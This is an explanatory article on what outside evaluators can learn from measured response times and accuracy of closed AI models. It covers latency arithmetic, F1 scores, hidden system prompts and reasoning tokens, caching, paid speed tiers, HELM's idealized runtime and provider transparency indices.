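# Evaluating closed AI models: what measured speed and accuracy can show when hardware, weights and training data are undisclosed

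## What can an outside evaluator see of a closed model?

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, on servers it controls. Outsiders can use the model only through a provider's service, if at all. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known such services. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.

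People evaluate closed models because they buy them, regulate them or want to know how good the technology has become. Mostly they measure how fast a model answers and how often it answers correctly. An outsider's measurements reflect the whole service, though. The model is one part of that service, and the provider discloses little about the rest.

La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, set this problem out systematically. Their title is the name for an arrangement in which a company hosts a model centrally and sells access by subscription or per use. They sort the difficulties under four headings:

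- Accessibility: users depend on commercial licences and prices. Running one large benchmark suite from 2022 entirely on models priced like GPT-3.5 would cost about $18,250 in fees.
- Reproducibility: providers replace and withdraw models, sometimes with little notice, and nobody can rerun an experiment on a model that has gone.
- Reliability: a good score may reflect test questions that the model met in training.
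- Trustworthiness: a model's explanation of its own answer is just more output from the same hidden process.

Some of this applies to open-weight models too, but La Malfa and colleagues point out that the most powerful models are also the hardest to analyse.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers usually charge by the token, so the same text costs more in languages that the model's software splits into more tokens. La Malfa and colleagues report costs up to fifteen times those of English.

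The prompt is the text given to the model. The model uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. The weights are the numbers used in that computation, often billions of them. The developer sets them by training, which means repeatedly adjusting them until the model predicts its training data well. That data includes enormous amounts of text from the web.

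Picking the next token is called sampling, and most services leave some of it to chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the probability of that token at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero the software should always take the top token and so give the same answer to the same prompt, but La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still varied. A careful evaluator therefore runs each question several times.

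### What the two measurements mean

Latency, the delay between sending a request and getting something back, depends on hardware because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model, has seven billion weights, which take up 28 gigabytes at four bytes each. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, roughly the figure for Nvidia's A100, needs 14 milliseconds to read them all. It therefore cannot give a single user more than about 71 tokens per second, unless the software generates several tokens per pass. Storing the weights in two bytes each doubles this limit, and using faster memory or splitting the model across several chips also raises it. A speed in tokens per second therefore describes a model running on particular hardware with particular software.

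Evaluators measure correctness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 news headlines, of which 50 report a bankruptcy, and the task is to find those 50. A program that answers "no" every time is 95% accurate but finds none of them.

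The F1 score avoids this problem by ignoring correct "no" answers. It is twice the number of correct finds, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The program that always answers "no" scores zero. A model that flags 40 headlines correctly and 20 wrongly, and misses 10, has an F1 score of 80/(80 + 20 + 10), or 0.73. Its accuracy is 97%, barely above that of the program that always answers "no".

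### The path of one request

An evaluator's program can send one of those headlines to a closed model through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the provider's servers. The request contains the headline, the question, the name of a model and perhaps a temperature. The evaluator knows exactly what the request contained and when it was sent. A chat window gives the evaluator less control. La Malfa and colleagues reported that, at the time, OpenAI let users set the temperature of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through its API but not on its website, and they warned that the two may not serve the same model.

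The network carries the request to a data centre, where it may wait for a free machine. The evaluator can measure the elapsed time but cannot see how long the queue is, what chips the provider uses, or how many other people's requests are running on the same chips.

The provider may add its own text, known as a system prompt, before the user's prompt. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of closed chat services use a hidden, undocumented system prompt. Claude is one of the few services whose provider publishes any part of the system prompt. Small changes in wording strongly affect a language model's output, so one service may outscore another because of instructions the evaluator has never read.

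One product name can cover several models, so the provider's software may also choose which one gets the request. An API reply normally includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and the evaluator has no weights to check it against.

Many current models produce reasoning tokens before the answer, and providers often bill for these without showing them. The system may also use a search engine or another tool. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which access to a calculator improved a model's arithmetic. An evaluator who did not know about the calculator would have attributed the improvement to the model. Providers also do not generally state their sampling method.

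Finally, filters check the output and can block or change it. They are also mostly undocumented. If the answer to the bankruptcy question is a refusal, the evaluator often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

A closed model returns text, all at once or in a stream, usually with a token count for billing. The evaluator can save all of it and record when each piece arrived. This record and the original request are all the evidence from one call.

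An outsider cannot reliably attribute a system's behaviour to the language model inside it, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. They see no dependable way to solve it while the provider controls the other components. An evaluator can still assess the product as a whole, provided that it stays the same, but cannot say why one product beats another. This matters less to a company choosing a supplier, which pays for the whole service anyway, than to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improves reasoning. The effects of the evaluator's own test software make the researcher's task harder still.

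### Four levels of access

How much an evaluator can do about any of this depends on what the developer lets them touch.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The model itself, to run on chosen hardware | Time it under known conditions, keep a fixed copy, inspect its internal workings |
| API with token probabilities | Text, plus the probability of each output token and sometimes of the runners-up | Score answers, time the service, measure confidence |
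| API with text only | Text, arrival times and usually token counts | Score answers, time the service |
| None | Whatever the developer publishes | Check the published claims for consistency |

An evaluator with a model's full weights can answer the most questions, but may still not know whether the model was trained on the test, because the weights do not reveal the training data.

Most methods of estimating a model's confidence need token probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know whether the model gave its top diagnosis a probability of 95%, or 40% with another disease close behind. An evaluator who sees only text can ask the model how sure it is, but the number it writes has no guaranteed relation to its internal probabilities. A cruder method is to send the same question 100 times and count the answers. This costs 100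 times as much and, for an answer that appears 40% of the time, leaves a standard error of about five percentage points. It also measures the whole service, including its filters.

The least accessible models are those that outsiders cannot query at all, such as BloombergGPT, a finance model that Bloomberg described in 2023 but did not release.

An evaluator with only a text API can still draw some conclusions. One success is enough to show that an AI system can do a certain task, even if undisclosed components helped. People can also independently check some answers, such as proofs, without knowing how the system produced them. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for both purposes. For evaluating a model or comparing two, they accept closed models "only in principle", on conditions that they believe no provider yet meets.

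### What providers disclose

Providers could fill many of these gaps by publishing the missing information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, is the most thorough record of whether they do. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) included a point for disclosing how long a model takes to perform a clearly specified task on clearly specified hardware. The time only needed to be given to one significant figure. The developer could choose the task, and the hardware did not have to be what it used for its customers.

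Of the ten developers, only Meta (for Llama 2) and Hugging Face (for BLOOMZ) met this criterion. The BLOOMZ task was to generate 100 tokens after a seven-token prompt on a single A100. Both models have open weights, so outsiders could have timed them without the developers' help. None of the seven closed developers met the criterion, and none of the ten disclosed the amount of computation involved. OpenAI had explicitly declined to give GPT-4's size or hardware in its technical report on the model.

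*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May that year, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Companies now had to give both the time and the computation for a stated task on stated hardware, and only IBM and Writer did. Writer's Palmyra X5 is a closed model, so a company can evidently keep its weights private and still publish a benchmarked speed. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on every indicator about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

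Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but that drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team made several indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. The list of companies also changed. Some individual cases show a clearer retreat from disclosure. OpenAI, for instance, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

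The companies give reasons for withholding this information. Wan and colleagues record that, for 27 of the indicators, Anthropic called the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that exact figures for training computation, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its systems.

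That argument is somewhat persuasive for speed as well. By the arithmetic above, the time per token on a known chip limits how many bytes of weights the chip can have read in that time, which is a clue to the model's size. It is harder to see what a competitor would learn from the overlap between training data and a public benchmark. A company could publish that overlap as a single percentage without disclosing anything else about its data.

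## What does a response time measured through an API include?

In a test on financial text, ChatGPT took about a thousand times as long as a small open-weight model to label a sentence. Shah and Chava (2023), in *Zero is Not Hero Yet*, tested whether ChatGPT could analyze financial text without being trained for it. The four tasks were deciding whether a sentence from the US central bank leaned towards tighter or looser monetary policy, judging the sentiment of financial news, spotting numerical claims, and picking out names.

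Shah and Chava tested ChatGPT and two open-weight models with 12 billion weights each, Dolly and H2O, zero-shot, which means that the prompt described the task but gave no solved examples. They compared them with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with well under a billion weights, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) on sentences labelled by people.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa generally got higher F1 scores than ChatGPT, though ChatGPT did well for a model working without labelled examples. RoBERTa took 3.85 milliseconds to process a central-bank sentence, and ChatGPT took 3.91 seconds. Shah and Chava put the difference at 1,000 times but noted that they did not know what hardware OpenAI was using. They ran RoBERTa on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card.

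The division is right (the exact ratio is 1,016), but the two times cover different work. RoBERTa reads the sentence once and gives each possible label a score. ChatGPT has to write out its label, and for three of the four tasks it was also prompted for an explanation. ChatGPT's time also includes the trip to OpenAI's servers and back, plus any queue there. A round trip over the internet can take tens of milliseconds, so even an instantaneous model behind an API would probably have measured slower than RoBERTa. *Zero is Not Hero Yet* leaves open whether RoBERTa read its sentences one at a time or in batches. If it read them in batches, 3.85 milliseconds is an average per sentence, and each result took longer than that to arrive.

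Shah and Chava ran the two open models on the same A6000 as RoBERTa. On the central-bank sentences, a 12-billion-weight model writing out its answer took over a thousand times as long on that card as fine-tuned RoBERTa. That part of the conclusion holds whatever hardware OpenAI was using. The open models were also slower than ChatGPT, except for Dolly on the names task (6.59 seconds to ChatGPT's 9.49). But these times cannot show whether ChatGPT's model is inherently faster than Dolly, because OpenAI may have had better chips.

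How much the gap matters depends on how people send their requests. Someone who sent ChatGPT 10,000 central-bank sentences one by one would wait almost 11 hours, compared with 39 seconds for RoBERTa. Sending 20 at a time would cut ChatGPT's total to about 33 minutes, if OpenAI's rate limits allowed it and the extra load did not slow the replies. RoBERTa's 39 seconds excludes the time people spent labelling its training data.

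### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

To work out how much of ChatGPT's 3.91 seconds was spent writing the answer, we need to know how response time grows with the answer's length. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for this in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*. The formula applies to transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Transformers handle a request in two phases.

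The first phase is prompt encoding. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the tokens in parallel in a single pass. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt. This pass also produces the first token of the answer.

Generation has to be sequential, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every further token needs its own pass, so an answer of o tokens takes o − 1 passes on top of the encoding. For a prompt of p tokens, the total time is:

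t(p, o) = encoding time(p) + (o − 1) × g + overhead

Here g is the time per generated token. The overhead is the time added by using an API instead of one's own machine, such as the network trip, the wait in the queue and interference from other people's requests.

The formula treats g as a constant, although each new token depends on more preceding text as the answer grows. Narayanan and colleagues justify this by counting operations. A model with l layers, each h numbers wide, needs about 24h²l × (1 + i/6h) operations to generate one more token after i earlier ones. OpenAI's davinci, a version of GPT-3, has a width of 12,288 and could handle at most 2,048 tokens, so the i/6h term never adds more than 3% and each token takes nearly the same number of operations.

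Encoding a prompt of p tokens takes about p times as many operations as generating one token, so encoding time also grows roughly in proportion to p. Short prompts are an exception because they do not give the chip enough parallel work to keep it busy.

Narayanan and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the relation between output length and time almost perfectly on their own A100 chips, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.999 for every model. The fit was looser but still good through the providers' APIs, with R² between 0.917 and 0.997.

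The approximation is less reliable for very long inputs. OpenAI's current models accept far more text than davinci did, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens. At davinci's width, a million tokens of earlier text would multiply the operations per new token by almost 15. Many newer models use methods that process earlier text with less computation, so the real factor may be much smaller, but outsiders do not know it.

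Narayanan and colleagues estimated the denoised runtime of J1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-weight model from AI21 Labs. Denoised runtime is the time a request takes on the provider's own system without queues or interference. Encoding a 512-token prompt took 0.268 seconds, and each generated token took 0.042 seconds. A 100-token answer would therefore take 4.4 seconds, only 6% of it for encoding. Doubling the prompt to 1,024 tokens adds about 0.2 seconds, as much as generating five more tokens.

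This suggests that most of ChatGPT's response time in Shah and Chava's test went to generating explanations. Suppose, as a guess, that encoding and overhead together took half a second and each token took 0.05 seconds. Then 3.91 seconds corresponds to an answer of 69 tokens, which is about right for a label and a sentence or two of explanation. A label of three tokens would have taken 0.6 seconds, making ChatGPT about 150 times slower than RoBERTa instead of 1,000.

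An evaluator can time the two phases separately if the provider streams the answer as the model writes it. The time to first token is the wait before any of the answer arrives. *FairBatching* (2025), a paper on scheduling requests, divides this wait into queueing and prompt encoding. An outside evaluator's measurement also includes network delay, and the evaluator cannot separate the three.

Output speed, in tokens per second, describes the second phase only if the evaluator starts timing at the first token. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measures it this way for hosted open-weight models. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the first arrives after two seconds and the rest over the next two. The output speed is about 50 tokens per second without the initial wait and 25 with it. Two evaluators can therefore correctly publish different speeds for the same service on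 the same day.

### Variation and load

Narayanan and colleagues made most of their API measurements in September and October 2022, and response times varied a lot even when the prompt and output lengths were fixed. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was around 0.2 for two of AI21's models and 0.55 for the third, J1-Grande. Even with the two steadier models, an occasional request took up to three times as long as usual. J1-Grande was often slower than J1-Jumbo despite having a tenth of the weights, so judging their relative size by speed would often have given the wrong answer.

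They also tested the effect of load by sending increasing numbers of simultaneous queries to v4-s3, an early Anthropic model. The runtime rose by up to a factor of two. Each data point was the fastest of ten trials, so a few unusually slow requests do not explain the increase.

Response times vary much more in newer measurements. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025), Bian, Yan and colleagues sent several services the same request every hour for five days in July 2025, asking for a story about a blackberry with output capped at 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. The coefficient of variation was 3.7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B on Together AI. On one day, the larger Llama was faster than the smaller one, as with AI21's models in 2022.

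These figures determine how many requests an evaluator needs. If the requests are independent, the relative standard error of an average is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of requests. With ten requests, that error would be about 1% for Gemini but 43% for Llama-3.1-70B. Even with 120 requests, one an hour for five days, it would be 12% for Llama-3.1-70B. The real error is probably larger, because a service that is slow one hour is likely to be slow the next.

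How much response times varied also appeared to depend on where requests were sent from. For Llama-3.1-70B, the coefficient of variation was 135% from Wisconsin, 106% from Utah and 43% from South Carolina. With variation this large, a few extreme requests could account for much of the difference.

Sharing machines with other customers seems to be an important cause of the variation. Bian and colleagues found that response times for the same model varied less on Together AI's dedicated machines, which serve only one customer, than on its shared service.

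On a shared service, a chip normally works on several people's requests at once, which is called batching. Reading the weights takes most of the time in each generation pass, and the chip can use one reading to produce the next token for every request in the batch. With 32 requests in the batch, the A100 running LLaMA-7B in the earlier example could in principle produce about 2,300 tokens per second in total, though each user would still get at most 71. In practice, a bigger batch slows each pass because the chip has to do more arithmetic and look back on more earlier text. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between higher throughput, which lets a provider serve more people, and keeping each person's wait tolerable.

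With batching, other people's requests can slow down every pass and so change g, but the runtime formula puts all interference into the overhead. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on a server whose internal timers the researchers could read. Heavier load added 48 seconds to a reasoning model's response time. In one series of tests, the time per token rose from 27–30 to 42–70 milliseconds, and generation time increased by more than waiting time did. An outsider's estimate of g therefore depends on how busy the service was.

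Load depends partly on the time of day and the day of the week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) cites evidence that people use these services most during working hours and on weekdays, although customers in different time zones may smooth out the peaks. The paper focuses on the risk that providers under heavy load will switch to methods that use less computation but give worse answers.

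The evaluator's own software can also add to the measured time. When a service rejects a request because the customer has sent too many, the software usually waits and tries again. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide, the company's client software does this up to twice by default for requests that exceed that mode's rate limit. A timer around the whole call then counts the rejections and pauses as response time. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a study of intermediaries that pass requests on to model providers, includes retries and pauses in its recorded times. It concludes that load, routing, the model and the network all affect latency, so a change is hard to attribute to any one of them.

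### Hidden reasoning tokens

In 2022 an evaluator could count the output tokens from the answer, but much of a reasoning model's output may be hidden. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on the problem. The reply includes the number of these tokens but not their text. In the guide's example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens.

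At 50 tokens per second, that example would take about 24 seconds to generate, but the 162 visible tokens would take only about three seconds. An evaluator who divided the visible tokens by the total time would get 7 tokens per second, about one-seventh of the actual speed.

Reasoning also complicates the time to first token, because the first token may be part of the reasoning. For someone waiting for an answer, the time to first answer token is more useful, since it includes all the reasoning that comes before it. OpenAI's guide suggests asking the model for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning to make an application feel faster. An evaluator who mistakes the preamble for the start of the answer will record a much shorter wait, even though the answer comes no sooner.

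A model can generate each token quickly and still take longer to answer a question. Bian and colleagues compared two open-weight models from Alibaba, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. QwQ was faster when both had to write the same amount, but slower on four mathematics problems where output length was not fixed, because it wrote many more tokens.

Roy, Elamparithy M and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*. They gave models logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules and a statement that either follows from them or does not. There were two test sets of 3,600 puzzles each, one using ordinary words and the other random strings of characters. The hours below are averages for one test set.

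| Model | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, random strings | Hours | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base (fine-tuned) | 74% | 55% | 0.1 | Nvidia RTX 6000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (fine-tuned) | 73% | 53% | 4.9 | Nvidia RTX 6000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% | 0.5 | Unknown (API) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% | 14.4 | Unknown (API) |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 90.6 | Unknown (API) |

GPT-5 took about 90 hours in total, or about 90 seconds per puzzle if the requests went out one at a time. GPT-4.1 took about half an hour, or half a second per puzzle. Roy and colleagues divide accuracy by hours to get an efficiency score, which is 640 for BART and 1.1 for GPT-5. They say the times are "not fully comparable" because they did not know the hardware behind the APIs.

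Hardware is probably not the main reason for GPT-5's 90.6 hours. Roy and colleagues allowed reasoning models 5,000 output tokens per puzzle and other models only 128. At 55 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens take 91 seconds, so a model that used nearly its whole allowance would take about as long as GPT-5 did. But GPT-5 would have missed some puzzles if it had run out of tokens, and it got almost everything right, so it probably used far fewer on average. In that case, it generated tokens more slowly than 55 per second, or the total includes waiting and retries. Roy and colleagues retried failed calls up to five times.

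The efficiency score is also unreliable because an evaluator can change it without changing the model. Sending ten requests at once might cut the hours GPT-5 takes to a tenth and raise its score tenfold. Comparing the two fine-tuned models is safer because both ran on an RTX 6000. Qwen, which generates text, took 49 times as long as BART for about the same accuracy. But Qwen also has about 12 times as many weights, so design is not the only difference between them.

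### Caching and speculative decoding

Prompt caching shortens the encoding phase. When two requests begin with the same text, the provider can reuse intermediate results from the first to process the second. According to OpenAI's guide, caching is on by default for supported models. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, so the short prompts in a study like Shah and Chava's would not qualify. Many benchmarks put the same long instructions or solved examples before every question, so their prompts do qualify.

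As a result, an evaluator who sends the same long prompt ten times to average out the noise may time one full encoding and nine shortened ones. The evaluator can't rely on getting the shorter time, either. OpenAI keeps the stored results on individual machines, and a request can use them only if it reaches the right machine, which depends partly on how busy that machine is. The reply gives the number of cached tokens, but OpenAI warns that a request can qualify for the cached price without any reduction in latency.

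Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model can check them in parallel because, as with a prompt, the tokens are already available. The software keeps the guesses that come before the first one the large model rejects. *FairBatching* describes the benefit as limited and points out that generation remains sequential, because each round of guesses has to wait for the result of the previous one.

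With this technique, the time per token depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose a round of guessing and checking takes 50 milliseconds. If a round yields 2.5 tokens on average, g is 20 milliseconds, but if the text is harder to predict and a round yields only 1.25, g is 40 milliseconds. A service could be twice as fast on routine computer code as on an unusual essay, with the same model and hardware. An evaluator who tested only one kind of text would miss this difference.

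### Paying for speed

Since 2022, providers have also begun to sell different speeds for the same model. OpenAI's Fast mode, called priority processing until July 2026, offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Its Batch and Flex tiers cost half the standard price and suit work that can wait. Bian and colleagues measured the effect of priority processing on GPT-4o in September 2025, soon after it became available. The mean response time fell from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds, and the coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 16%.

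Paid tiers can speed up different parts of a request. Anthropic also advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for its fast mode, but according to its guide, the gain is mainly in output speed, not time to first token. xAI's *Priority Processing* moves paying customers' requests ahead of standard traffic, which typically improves both. For a one-word answer, nearly all the time is spent waiting for the first token, so Anthropic's fast mode would make little difference, while xAI's tier might help considerably.

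Customers do not always get the tier they asked for. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some of their Fast mode requests at standard speed. This could happen to an evaluator who starts a large benchmark all at once, and their average response time would then mix requests from both tiers. Each reply includes the tier OpenAI used, so the evaluator can separate the results afterwards.

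Providers promise little about speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a target of more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time, for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists similar targets for older models but none for the GPT-6 series.

The largest advertised speed difference involves a change of hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from Cerebras and generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as standard processing. This gives a rough idea of how much the hardware that Shah and Chava could not identify might have affected their timings. If a similar change had made ChatGPT 14 times faster, it would have labelled a central-bank sentence in 0.28 seconds, still 73 times as long as RoBERTa took. Most reported speed differences between closed models are much smaller, and a twofold difference could come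 entirely from the service tier.

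## Can the speeds of closed models be compared fairly?

A company choosing a supplier compares speeds to learn which service will answer its customers sooner. Someone designing a model wants to know how a design choice affects speed, which is hard to tell unless every model in the comparison runs on the same chips. The three main approaches are to estimate how long each model would take on the same hardware, to time each service as customers get it, and to run the models on hardware that anyone can inspect.

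### Idealized and denoised runtime

Stanford's HELM project made an early attempt to put models on common hardware. It tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks and measured efficiency, accuracy and five other qualities. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) explain that they did not simply compare response times because those also reflect differences in providers' chips, software and queues, and the project wanted to compare the models themselves.

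Denoised runtime estimates how long a request would take without queues or interference, which gives users a best case. Idealized runtime estimates how long the same request would take if every model ran on the same specified hardware and software.

Narayanan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HELM, found a cheap way to estimate both. For the denoised runtime, the procedure is:

1. Send synthetic prompts of a fixed size, such as 512 tokens, through the provider's API, and ask for a different number of output tokens each time.
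2. Repeat each combination several times and keep only the fastest result.
3. Fit a straight line to the fastest times, with output length on the horizontal axis. The point where the line meets the vertical axis gives the time for encoding the prompt.
4. Do the same for other prompt sizes, subtract the encoding time from each total, and fit one line to what remains. Its slope is the time per generated token.

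Some evaluators keep the fastest of several trials because queues and interference can only add time. If five trials take 3.1, 3.0, 4.4, 3.0 and 9.2 seconds, the average is 4.5 seconds, but the minimum of 3.0 is probably closer to the time the system needs. The minimum still includes any delay that affects every trial, such as the network trip, or batching on a service that is always busy.

With these two lines, an evaluator can use the runtime formula to estimate the time for any request without timing every question in a benchmark.

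To measure the idealized runtime, Narayanan and colleagues followed the same steps on their own Nvidia A100 chips, using Nvidia's Megatron software. They ran each model on the fewest chips that could hold it, which was one for AI21's J1-Grande, four for Anthropic's v4-s3 and eight for OpenAI's davinci.

They did not have the closed models' weights, so they built untrained copies with the right number and width of layers. A chip takes as long to multiply random numbers as trained ones, so each copy runs at the right speed even though its output is gibberish.

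Timing an untrained copy of a model works less well for some newer systems. For example, speculative decoding would save no time in such a test, because the draft model's guesses would almost never match the untrained copy's output.

### How common hardware changed the ranking

For a 512-token prompt and a 100-token answer, davinci's idealized runtime on the A100s is about 8.2 seconds (0.178 seconds for encoding, plus 0.081 seconds for each of the 99 tokens after the first). Its denoised runtime through OpenAI's API is about 3.0 seconds (0.045 + 99 × 0.030).

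Narayanan and colleagues found that the idealized runtime was longer than the denoised one 64.2% of the time for OpenAI's models, 15.7% of the time for AI21's and never for the other providers'. They had expected the idealized runtime to be the shortest, followed by the denoised runtime and then the raw response time, as should happen if their hardware and software were at least as fast as the provider's. Raw times did exceed denoised ones in 96.6% of cases. The idealized runtimes were probably longer for some models because OpenAI and AI21 had made improvements that the reference system lacked.

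The same calculation for the four models with published parameters gives these times:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Denoised runtime (provider's system) | Idealized runtime (A100s and Megatron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Grande | 17 | 2.3 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| davinci | 175 | 3.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| J1-Jumbo | 178 | 4.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| v4-s3 | 52 | 5.8 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

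Of the four models, davinci was the second fastest on its provider's own system but the slowest when all four ran on the same hardware, while v4-s3 rose from last place to second.

Narayanan and colleagues then compared speed with accuracy on four HELM tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, college chemistry, yes-or-no reading questions, and classifying terms of service. For each task they identified the efficiency frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Davinci was on the frontier in all four tasks when they used raw response times, but in none when they used idealized runtimes. A customer in 2022 therefore had good reason to consider davinci, but a developer who copied its design would probably not have matched its speed.

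But the idealized figures depend heavily on Megatron. The time per token divided by the number of layers is 0.84 milliseconds for davinci, J1-Jumbo and v4-s3, even though v4-s3's layers are much narrower. This suggests that Megatron took about the same time to run each layer regardless of width, and that davinci came last mainly because it had the most layers (96, against 76 for J1-Jumbo).

The chips could have run much faster. At two bytes per weight, davinci takes up 350 gigabytes, which eight A100s, each reading 2,000 gigabytes per second, need at least 22 milliseconds to read. Megatron took 81 milliseconds per token and OpenAI's service took 30, so OpenAI could have reached 30 on the same eight chips with better software. With software that came close to the chips' limit, davinci and J1-Jumbo would have been almost equally fast, because they are almost the same size.

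Some of the denoised figures are also questionable. By these estimates, OpenAI's service encoded a 1,024-token prompt in 0.033 seconds, less than the 0.045 seconds for a prompt half as long. This discrepancy is either noise or a sign that OpenAI was reusing stored results. It barely affects the 100-token example, because encoding accounts for less than 2% of the denoised runtime there.

The format of a multiple-choice question can even change which model is faster. HELM tested two formats, one that sends a separate request for each possible answer and one that lists all the answers in a single, longer request. On one commonsense test, the open-weight model BLOOM took 0.075 seconds with separate requests and 0.271 seconds with a single request. OPT, another open-weight model of almost the same size on the same infrastructure, took 0.71 and 0.187 seconds. BLOOM was therefore about nine times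 as fast as OPT with separate requests, but somewhat slower with a single request.

Liang and colleagues found no strong overall trade-off between accuracy and speed, though they had thought more accurate models might be slower. Much of the variation in denoised runtime came from the length of each task's questions and answers. They left efficiency out of their head-to-head rankings because they thought comparing models on speed alone was not meaningful.

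Runtime also doesn't reflect how many chips a model uses. By the idealized figures, davinci takes about twice as long as J1-Grande and runs on eight chips instead of one, so it uses 17 times as much chip time. Narayanan and colleagues therefore calculated an idealized cost, which multiplies the runtime by the number of chips and the price of renting them. Older V100 chips are cheaper by the hour, but they were both slower and more expensive for this work, partly because many of the models needed twice as many of them.

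Outsiders need to know a model's architecture to calculate its idealized runtime, and this is the biggest obstacle to using the metric today. Narayanan and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed their architectures, and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found no more openness about architecture at OpenAI, Google or xAI. The metric is still used mostly where the architecture is public or assumed, as in *Breaking the ICE* (2025), which uses it to estimate energy use. A developer could still publish an idealized runtime without revealing the model's architecture, but the figures would be comparable only if every developer used the same task, chips and software.

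### Timing the service that customers get

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and services, measures the speed of endpoints as an ordinary developer would experience it. Version 3 of its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, dated 3 November 2026, uses four workloads. Three are single requests, with inputs of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens respectively. The fourth consists of longer jobs in which the model works over several turns and uses tools.

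The company runs the tests every six hours and sends several requests at once to imitate normal use. Every endpoint in a run gets the same prompts, drawn from a large and varied set because speculative decoding makes speed depend on the kind of text.

For each workload, Artificial Analysis takes the median of a run's measurements and averages these medians over five days, or about 20 runs. This reduces the effect of a single very slow request and covers different times of day. An endpoint's headline speed is the average of its workload results, each counted equally. If an endpoint cannot accept 100,000-token prompts, the company averages the results from the other workloads. This probably makes the endpoint look faster, because long prompts take longer to encode.

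A request that fails because of the endpoint, including one rejected because of a rate limit, counts as a speed of zero. A provider therefore can't improve its score by turning requests away when it is busy.

Artificial Analysis runs all its tests from one Google Cloud region, us-central1. It acknowledges that this may favour providers with servers nearby, since the time to first token includes the network trip. It is considering more locations. A customer in Singapore could see a different ranking for short answers, where the network trip is a larger share of the total time.

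Version 3 also changed the definition of output speed to include the wait for the first token. Suppose a service waits ten seconds and then produces 1,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, for a total of 20 seconds. Its speed is 100 tokens per second under the old definition and 50 under the new one. Anyone comparing that service's published speeds from October and December 2026 could wrongly conclude that it had become half as fast.

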